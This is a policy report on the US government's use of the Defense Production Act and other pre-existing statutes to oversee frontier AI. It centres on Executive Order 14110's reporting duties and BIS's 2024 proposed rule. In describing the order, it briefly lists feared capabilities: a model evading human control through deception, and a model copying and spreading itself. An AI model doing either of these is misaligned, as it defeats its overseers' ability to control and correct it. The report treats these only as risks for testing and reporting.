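# Using the Defense Production Act and Other Existing Laws to Oversee AI

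## How a government can oversee AI with laws written for other purposes

The United States has mostly overseen its most advanced AI with laws that Congress passed for other reasons. These AI systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and lawmakers often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. To supervise AI developers, officials have used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the President demand information from industry and require companies to fill government orders first. They have also used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require a license before goods, software or technical know-how go abroad, and statutes that govern what federal agencies buy and from whom.

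An existing authority is a power that Congress gave the executive branch in an earlier statute for a purpose other than AI oversight. The alternative is an AI-specific statute, in which a legislature sets duties for AI developers or creates powers over them. Debates about the American use of existing authorities are mainly about how long the resulting measures can last and what gives the government the right to take them. Both questions depend on how a few words in an old statute become an obligation on a company.

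### From a statute to a letter

Overseeing AI under existing laws starts with a delegated power, which is one that Congress has given to the President or an agency by statute. Congress delegates largely because agencies have technical expertise and can settle details that a statute leaves open, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. Critics object that the officials who settle those details are only indirectly accountable to voters. Less precise statutes leave these officials more discretion, and statutes about emergencies and national defense tend to be imprecise.

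Congress can amend or repeal a delegated power by passing a bill. It can also include a sunset clause in the statute, so that the statute expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. A court can remove the power only if it finds the statute unconstitutional, but it can rule that something the President or an agency has done exceeds the power.

Presidents often use delegated powers by executive order, a signed written directive to the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, points out that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines such orders or grants a general power to issue them. An order has legal force only where the President can rely on his own constitutional power or on one that Congress delegated. It stays in force after he leaves office, but any successor can revoke it without consulting Congress. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal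 contractors post a notice telling employees they need not join a union. The next three presidents each revoked his predecessor's order on the subject within a month of taking office: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009.

Congress can cancel an executive order that rests on power it delegated to the President, but the President can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order, or it can write the order's terms into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia. A President can now lift those sanctions only by the procedure in that statute. A company that objects to an order ordinarily sues the officials who enforce it, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies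 make decisions and how judges review them, does not cover the President.

Those officials may make a rule to carry out the order or to use a power that Congress gave their agency directly. A valid rule binds companies and courts just as a statute does, so Congress requires agencies to follow a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule and names the legal authority behind it. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, publishes the final rule with its reasons and responses, and usually waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. White House officials review significant rules during this process.

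To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to repeat the steps it followed to issue it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, so a new administration cannot repeal one with just a signature. Congress can overturn a rule through a joint resolution under fast-track procedures. A court can set a rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority under the statute, violated the Constitution or skipped a required step.

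Agencies can do a good deal without notice and comment. Congress exempted guidance documents, contract matters, and military and foreign affairs functions from the process, and an agency can also go straight to a final rule when the full process would be impracticable or against the public interest. Those exemptions cover much of the government's dealings with AI companies, because it buys their products, uses some of them for military purposes and decides what the companies may export.

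The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the defense industrial base, can send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license for a given export. BIS does not publish a proposal or take comments. It can withdraw the letter about as easily as it sent it, and how far a court can review the letter depends on the statute behind it.

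### Layering, conversion and drift

Political scientists have terms for the ways rules change without anyone repealing them. In the *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate such change or treat it as minor adjustment, and they listed its common forms. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen used that list and tried to explain when each form occurs.

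Layering means adding new rules on top of existing ones or beside them. In Mahoney and Thelen's example, a school system adds vouchers. The neighborhood schools keep all their old rules, but vouchers can slowly undermine those schools and the local financing they depend on.

Conversion means using an existing law for a new purpose without changing its text. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing was also in restraint of trade, and so used the Act to hinder labor unions.

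Drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because the world changes and the rule's text does not. The federal minimum wage is the standard example. Congress has not indexed it to inflation, so it loses value when prices rise unless Congress raises it. Hacker and colleagues observe that people who want that result need only block the updates. A rule that identifies frontier models by a fixed amount of computation can drift too. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

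The reporting duty that President Biden ordered in October 2023 combined conversion and layering. It relied on an old power in the Defense Production Act to demand information from industry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used to survey defense suppliers. The administration converted that power by applying it to companies training large AI models, without any change by Congress to the law's wording. The order also added a new layer, a continuing duty to report on training runs above a certain size. The surveys had involved no such duty, and BIS could go on running them as before.

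Mahoney and Thelen would expect this mixture only under certain conditions. They argue that conversion is likely where officials have wide discretion over how to read a rule and opponents have few means of blocking them. Where opponents can block a great deal, reformers tend to layer instead, or to let rules drift. Mahoney and Thelen also note that someone with a strong veto over one institution may have none over another. That seems to be why conversion is possible in Washington, even though a bill can die at so many points. A determined minority in the Senate can stop a new AI law but not a President's new reading of a 1950 law, because overruling him would itself take a new law.

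### Durability and legitimacy

A measure's durability depends on how well it withstands four threats: a new president, a court challenge, the expiry of the statute that authorizes it, and a change of mind by the same government that adopted it. These risks vary with the type of measure. An executive order is most vulnerable to a new president. A rule is harder for a new president to undo, but it gives challengers a long public record to attack. Both usually lose their legal basis if the statute lapses, however carefully the agency acted. Changes of mind get less attention than elections, but they matter a great deal for letters and contract terms, which the officials who wrote them can drop within days.

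A policy can be wise without being legitimate. Legitimacy depends on whether Congress authorized the measure, whether the public could comment before it took effect, whether the government publishes its reasons and treats like cases alike, and whether a court can review what it did. A rule that an agency made under a clear statute, after notice and comment, does well on all of these criteria. Even a sensible policy may do badly on all of them if the government imposes it through a letter to one company under a vague power.

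The two qualities often go together, since the slow steps that give outsiders a say also make a rule slow to undo. But either can exist without the other. A confidential arrangement might last for years if no court can review it and no later administration chooses to change it. A rule with an exemplary public record can lapse because Congress missed a renewal date.

When officials use an old law for a new purpose, the hard question is whether the wording Congress passed covers that use. Judges decide this, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has made two changes that leave them less likely to side with the government.

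One limit on this approach is the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* defines it as the principle that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide an issue of major national significance. A merely plausible reading of a statute is not enough. The Supreme Court had reasoned this way before but first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in 2022. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed the main cases. The Court had declined to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid provisions as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt, the words "best system of emission reduction" as authorizing a nationwide move away from coal, or a workplace safety statute as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. Roberts treated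 the scale of the claimed power and the lack of any precedent for it as warning signs, and he refused to exempt emergency statutes. Only two justices joined him on this, while three others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Law professor Ronald Levin therefore suggests in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to. That conclusion may be premature, because Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump's Unilateral Actions* counts the three dissenters as supporters of the doctrine too. For AI, the doctrine probably most restricts ambitious uses of old laws. Requiring a few companies to report on their training runs is far smaller in scale than canceling $430 billion of debt, but a licensing scheme for every frontier model, based on a statute from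 1950, would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

The other change applies to questions of any size. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the disputed point. If it had not, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if another reading seemed better. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give an agency's view respect, and courts have historically given the most respect to readings that officials adopted soon after a statute passed and kept consistently. A first application of the 1950 Defense Production Act to AI has neither advantage. But the ruling preserves discretion that Congress has granted. If the best reading of a statute lets an agency decide a matter, judges only set the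 limits of that power and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Many national-security statutes grant broad discretion of this kind, so officials who rely on them lose less from the end of *Chevron* than an agency whose case depends on one ambiguous word.

### Why governments reach for old laws

A contributor writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2023 that a polarized Congress was unlikely to pass the clear authorization courts now look for under the major questions doctrine, so the doctrine's main effect would be less regulation. Presidents of both parties have responded to the same deadlock in Congress by acting alone. Bloomberg Government groups Trump's tariffs with Biden's student debt relief and vaccine mandates, Obama's clean energy rules and some of George W. Bush's national security policies.

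Speed is another attraction. A President can sign an order in a day, and an agency can send a letter almost as fast, while even an uncontested rule takes months and a statute may take years. Some officials also want to keep their actions from the public, to protect classified information and trade secrets or to avoid an argument. Congress requires publication of most executive orders that bind the public, but Richards reports one scholar's view that a President can avoid this requirement by calling the directive something else.

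AI developers may prefer oversight under existing laws to a permanent regulator, because it usually involves an agency they already know and a limited set of duties, and it may lapse or be ended by the next administration. They also have reasons to dread it. A company that receives a letter from the agency may have no published standard to point to, no assurance that its competitors got the same letter, and little chance of a hearing before it must comply.

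Safety advocates may welcome existing laws because the government can use them now, while a bill waits in committee and AI models keep improving. But they may fear another revocation, as well as the purpose for which Congress wrote these powers. One administration used the Defense Production Act to ask companies for safety information, but the Act also lets the government compel companies to supply it with goods and services, and a later administration may find that power more useful.

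## 1950 to 2022: what the Defense Production Act allowed before AI

After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Truman asked Congress for powers to direct American industry toward the war. Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, trace the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the executive branch similar control during the Second World War and largely lapsed after 1945.

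The original Act had seven titles. It let the President put defense orders first, ration consumer goods, requisition materials and property (Title II), fix wages and prices (Title IV), force settlements in some labor disputes (Title V) and restrict consumer and real estate credit (Title VI). Congress let those four numbered titles lapse in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII, subject to a sunset clause. Because the original bill dealt so broadly with the economy, Congress gave it to its banking committees, whose successors still handle the Act.

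### Orders, money and information

Title I contains two powers. The more familiar one lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. Commerce Department rules give these orders one of two ratings. A "DO" order goes ahead of ordinary commercial business, and a "DX" order, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, goes ahead of both. The Defense Department puts the DO rating on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. A contractor can pass the rating on to its own suppliers, and the Act protects a company from contract claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

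The other power in Title I is allocation. The President can decide who gets materials, services and the use of facilities, and can attach whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the government used this power during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Baker found almost no use of it since then, and he compares the wording to something executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The President cannot use Title I for employment contracts, needs a joint resolution of Congress to control wages or prices, and must find that a material is scarce and essential before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. How far Title I could compel an AI company was an academic question until 2026,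 when the Pentagon threatened to use it against one.

Title III lets the President use financial support to get companies to produce more of what the country needs for its defense. He can offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy, and can install equipment in private factories. Before buying or subsidizing something, he must determine that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time. Purchases and subsidies to fix a shortfall also need an act of Congress if they total more than $50 million. He can waive both requirements in a national emergency, or when he finds that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and presidents have done so fairly often.

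Title VII contains the act's definitions and various other powers. It protects companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under government-approved agreements, and it provides the legal basis for reviewing foreign purchases of American companies. Its section 705 lets the government demand information, a power the Biden administration later applied to AI developers.

### Section 705

The Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (50 U.S.C. 4555). He can inspect premises and property, take sworn testimony, and require people to keep records and submit reports. He can use these powers wherever "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act.

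"Any person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships, associations, and state and local governments. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the term may also include universities, labor unions and charities. A company can receive a demand even if it sells nothing to the military.

The main limit on Section 705 is that it exists to serve the rest of the Act, so the government has to connect its questions to national defense in some way. Congress made that connection easier to show in 2003, when it added a sentence confirming that the power extends to "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. An agency therefore seems able to study an industry without planning a particular priority order or subsidy. But a competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure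 that no federal agency already has adequate data.

President George H. W. Bush thought the power could go too far. In his *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, which Baker quotes, he warned that in peacetime such inquiries "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Bush told officials to seek some of the information voluntarily, but he left section 705 available for other programs.

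If a company requests confidential treatment for the information it provides, or the President decides that the information is confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully discloses protected information faces the same punishment as a company that willfully refuses to provide information: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

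In 1992, Congress raised the fine for refusing from $1,000 to $10,000. A House bill would raise it to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Even $100,000 is small for a large company. An executive would probably worry more about the prison term, or about a federal judge, who can order the company to comply with a subpoena and punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

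### How a survey works

President Obama delegated section 705 to the Secretary of Commerce in a 2012 executive order. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it mostly for what it calls industrial base assessments, which study whether American companies can make what national defense depends on. BIS's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) set out the procedure in a new part of the Commerce Department's regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 702). Baker reports that only two people or organizations commented on the proposal.

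A study usually starts with a request from another agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the scope, checks that it does not already have the data, and sends each company a letter explaining the survey's aims. The questionnaire typically covers suppliers, customers, sales, finances, employment, and research and development. Under the regulations reproduced in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys*, someone with authority must certify that the answers are complete and correct. A company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied, and a nondisclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse it from answering. BIS may exempt companies that have no physical presence in the United States, have nothing to do with the technology, or have been in business for less than a year. It can also extend a deadline, generally by no more than two weeks. If a company does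 not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then ask a court to enforce it.

BIS treats everything that companies submit in a survey as confidential, so the public sees only the resulting study. The regulations define a survey as a request for data to support such a study, which makes it a project with an end. The statute is broader, because it covers reports and record-keeping and does not specify how often the President may require them.

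One of these studies was about AI. In defense authorization acts for fiscal years 1991 and 1993, Congress told the Defense and Commerce departments to report on technologies important to both next-generation weapons and American competitiveness. An office in Commerce sent questionnaires to companies and universities and consulted experts. It published the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* in August 1994, according to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995).

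The assessment estimated the world market for AI at about $900 million in 1993, with the United States accounting for more than 60 percent. Commerce combined the replies from AI vendors and found that they had taken in more than $224 million between 1989 and 1992 but had lost about $11 million, with a profit only in 1990. The federal government paid for about three quarters of American AI research, most of it through the Defense Department, whose research budget was falling. The companies surveyed doubted that business would make up the difference, particularly for basic research. The assessment warned that the American lead was shrinking and recommended a group of experts from industry, universities and government to guide research and commercialization.

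The assessment cites the two authorization acts, not section 705, as the source of its mandate. Baker nevertheless lists it among BIS's industrial base assessments, and by 2021 he had found no later one on AI. It is a useful precedent for asking AI companies detailed questions. But Commerce was studying a small industry it wanted to help, and it published findings about markets and research budgets. Officials who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon need quite different information.

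BIS still conducts surveys of the older kind. In November 2026, Newsroom America ran a Pentagon announcement that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

### What counts as national defense

All of the Act's major powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which has changed a good deal since 1950. The term then covered the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with national defense. This definition was already loose and somewhat circular, but it kept the focus on defense agencies.

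The Act's current definition of "national defense" covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, among others, along with "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness under federal disaster law in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure aid to foreign countries in 2009. The definition does not mention AI, but Baker concluded in 2021 that the Act applied to it because Congress had extended the law from the traditional defense industry to critical infrastructure and critical technologies.

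At first, presidents used the wider definition for emergencies. Neenan and Nicastro give the examples of natural gas for utilities facing blackouts in 2001, flood protection in Louisiana in 2013 and disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017. The Act was still used mostly for routine defense contracting until the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump invoked it in spring 2020 to obtain ventilators and masks, and in the second half of that year his administration used it eighteen times to steer raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration used it to help Merck produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted at least 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021.

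In April 2020 Trump invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open, and Baker asks whether an order under the Act could override workplace health and safety rules. Congress normally says explicitly when it wants one law to override others, and it had not done so here. Still, some members of Congress complained mainly that Trump had been too slow to use the Act. Congress also increased funding. In 2019 it appropriated $53.6 million to the fund that pays for Title III, and it then provided $1 billion for the Act in 2020 and another $10 billion in 2021.

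The Biden administration's use of Title III to expand production of clean energy technologies was more divisive, and some members of Congress objected that this was not what the law was for. The text gave Biden more support than one might expect, because the Act includes energy production in its definition of national defense and its opening findings call for greater reliance on solar, wind, geothermal and biomass power. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, draws attention to this oddity in a law from the Korean War.

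An opinion piece in The Hill asked people who welcomed Biden's decision how they would feel if a later president made the same finding about coal. In April 2026 Trump found that natural gas infrastructure was essential to national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that by October the Act's money was going to a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

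### A flexible tool or a wartime law that outgrew its purpose

Commentators disagree about how to interpret this history. On one view, Congress deliberately made the law flexible, since it wrote the broad definitions, widened them several times, and kept funding and renewing the Act after presidents found new uses for it. Dodge (2024) considers the Act among the government's most powerful and adaptable tools for industrial policy, and thinks the problem is that most agencies do not use it effectively.

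Baker also reads the text as broadly as it is written. He calls section 705 clearly written and strong, and in April 2021, two and a half years before the executive order on AI, he suggested using it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected resistance. Companies outside the traditional defense industry might argue that the government's demand had too little to do with national defense, or violated their rights to free speech or against unreasonable searches. Judges would have little to guide them, since most of the leading cases on the Act date from the 1950s. Baker therefore wanted Congress to debate the Act's use for AI and amend it before a crisis.

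In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) argues that a limited wartime tool has become a general economic power. He says administrations of both parties keep expanding the idea of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The energy cases fit this account well. Two presidents with opposite energy policies each declared their own preference essential to national defense, and the law let them fund it.

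The original Act was broader than "limited" suggests. It let Truman fix prices and requisition property, and the Army War College's *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* notes that later amendments reduced the president's ability to manage the economy. Congress removed the most drastic powers in 1953 but over the following decades allowed presidents to use the remaining ones for more purposes. It did much of this by voting on new definitions, so habit is unlikely to explain the expansion.

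The renewals are weaker evidence that Congress approved of how presidents used the Act. Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023, but many of these renewals were short stopgaps. A member who disliked one use of the Act could seldom vote against that use alone, and letting the whole law lapse would have disrupted the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing. Presidents have had reason to keep members voting on the law as a whole. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991), the White House opposed a House bill that would have rewritten parts of the Act, and instead asked for "a simple extension".

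Congress explicitly approved industry studies under Section 705 in 2003, nine years after the Commerce Department had published one on AI, so a survey of AI companies would have had fairly strong legal support. But as of 2022, Congress had never voted on whether to require AI developers to keep the government informed about the safety of their models.

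## October 2023 to January 2025: mandatory reports on large training runs

President Biden created a duty of this kind without asking Congress. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 tasks for federal agencies in the order and found only two longer executive orders in American history, both manuals for courts-martial. In most of the order, Biden told agencies how to use AI or how to apply their existing powers to it, but in section 4.2 he directed the Commerce Department to make private companies report on the largest AI models and the computers that train them.

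### Who had to report, and on what

The order (Federal Register 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duty. The duty applied to any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards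 for its users.

These companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how they guarded the weights. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who steals them and has enough computing power can run the model. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model fail or do harm, and explain what they had done in response.

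The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state actors obtain or use biological weapons, discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy and spread itself.

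Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government, even if they trained no models themselves. Another part of section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but that part relied on a different statute.

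Whether a model is dual-use depends on what it can do, which its developer may not know until after training. Biden therefore set thresholds based on the amount of computation, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

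### How large the thresholds were

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with one trillion (10^12) parameters would therefore reach the threshold when

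6 × 10^12 × tokens = 10^26

which gives about 1.67 × 10^13, or 16.7 trillion tokens. A model half that size would need twice as many. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of them at a time would need 167 trillion tokens.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, after training it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations for that training run, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23, which the law firm Morrison Foerster cites in *The AI Executive Order*. OpenAI's figure is about 1/318 of the general threshold, but the same amount of computation spent on a model of DNA sequences would have been about three times the biological threshold. *The AI Executive Order* also relays a Biden official's remark, first reported by Time, that the government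 had set the general threshold so that existing models would fall below it and the next generation would probably exceed it.

The number of chips needed for a reportable cluster depends on the type of chip. At the time, developers usually trained large models on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's data sheet, which Morrison Foerster cites, lists a maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, about 50,500 chips reach 10^20 operations per second. But that rate depends on sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, and developers seldom train large models that way. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so a reportable cluster needs about 101,000 of them.

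The order did not specify which rate to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the lower one in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) counted operations "without sparsity".

A cluster just at the threshold could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Real training runs leave much of a chip's capacity unused, and at 40 percent of the maximum, the same job would take about a month. At that efficiency, a company with 20,000 H100s could do it in about five months. The company would have had to report the model even though its cluster was far below the threshold for reporting clusters.

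Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to do so, particularly those that did not want to share sensitive information. It noted that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under the limits in American export controls.

### What the government collected

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said publicly that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) quoted her remarks in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, but found that the department had published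 no further details of the requirement by July.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) later commented on the survey's questions in *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Its comments suggest that BIS asked when a company would pause the development or release of a model, what role outside evaluators played, how its models scored on general benchmarks, and what its tests for dangerous capabilities had found. SIIA wanted room for longer explanations. It argued that the right safeguards often matter more than a pause, and that outside evaluators can seldom judge whether a model is fit for release. It also warned that companies can game benchmarks and that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was still young.

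BIS did not publish a list of the companies that answered. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report. The companies' first answers probably dealt more with plans and security than with finished models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024, BIS still believed that this threshold exceeded the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

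The safety test results were not comparable either. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials could learn what each developer had found by its own methods but would have had trouble ranking the models by risk.

The Defense Production Act protects information that companies give the government in confidence, but that does not explain why BIS did not publish even the questions it asked them. In January 2024 the foundation arm of Americans for Prosperity (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records showing why the administration had invoked the Defense Production Act for AI. The group objected to the reporting requirement, but its lawsuit did not ask a judge to strike the requirement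 down.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

As was usual, no one had to answer the survey until BIS sent it out. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, the existing survey regulations contained no automatic reporting duty. BIS proposed adding one on September 11, 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

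Companies above the thresholds would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing relevant activities planned for the next six months. If a company decided in March to start a large training run in September, it would have had to give notice by April 15. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete response. It would have had seven days to answer a request for clarification, but could have asked for more time. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

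BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but applied it to a single training run. Biden's order had applied it to all the computation used to train a model, so a model trained in stages could be treated differently under the two rules. BIS would survey models based on biological data separately. For clusters, BIS raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. These changes would have exempted some clusters with slower connections but covered linked machines spread over several sites.

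The questions could also have gone beyond Biden's order, which listed training activities, model weights and red-team results. In the Federal Register notice, BIS said the order also covered other information about a model's safety and reliability, and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. Section 4.2 of the order contains no such category. BIS might have justified these questions under the Defense Production Act itself, but companies would have found it hard to predict what the government could ask them.

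BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS planned to collect the information under a general approval that the White House budget office had already given for BIS's industrial surveys, and it did not think the extra hours required a new estimate.

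Three trade associations told BIS that the estimate was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that a single report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, business forecasting and legal teams, and asked for one report a year. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) would have accepted two. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions, and for permission to confirm that a cluster was still running instead of reporting on it again.

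All three groups worried about leaks. The Chamber and CCIA asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether they would be exempt. SIIA also objected to sending the reports by email, even in encrypted attachments. If BIS sent the password in another email, an intruder in the mailbox could find both. Opponents of the whole system had already raised the risk of leaks. At a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, cited a Brookings Institution scholar's warning that the data could become a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers.

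None of the three comments disputed BIS's authority to collect the information. The trade groups mostly wanted lighter and more predictable reporting requirements. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models to avoid putting their developers at a disadvantage.

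Groups concerned about the dangers of advanced AI supported the reports, and some wanted more. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies those dangers, proposed extra reports on significant unexpected developments and suggested matching the reporting schedule to the usual length of a large training run. The scheduling suggestion was sensible, because a company that changed its plans just after a quarterly deadline could be weeks into a run before it next had to contact BIS. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed BIS's proposal in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

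BIS closed the comment period on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. It had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

### Reports without a power to stop a model

Some critics described section 4.2 as though companies needed permission to build or release a model. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, had encouraged such readings when he told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar".

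Section 4.2 set no standard that companies had to meet. It gave the Commerce Department no power to block a training run, delay a release or make a company fix a dangerous model. A developer could be punished under the Defense Production Act for refusing to answer, but not for reporting alarming test results, and it could release the model despite those results.

It is less clear whether companies might eventually have had to run particular tests. In a letter that Chilson quotes, twenty state attorneys general interpreted section 4.2 as requiring developers to "conduct various tests based on federal regulations". The order required companies to report results from tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so the administration could have tried to use that guidance to decide which tests companies ran. But the wording could also mean that companies only had to report tests they had chosen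 to run, and neither reading required them to pass.

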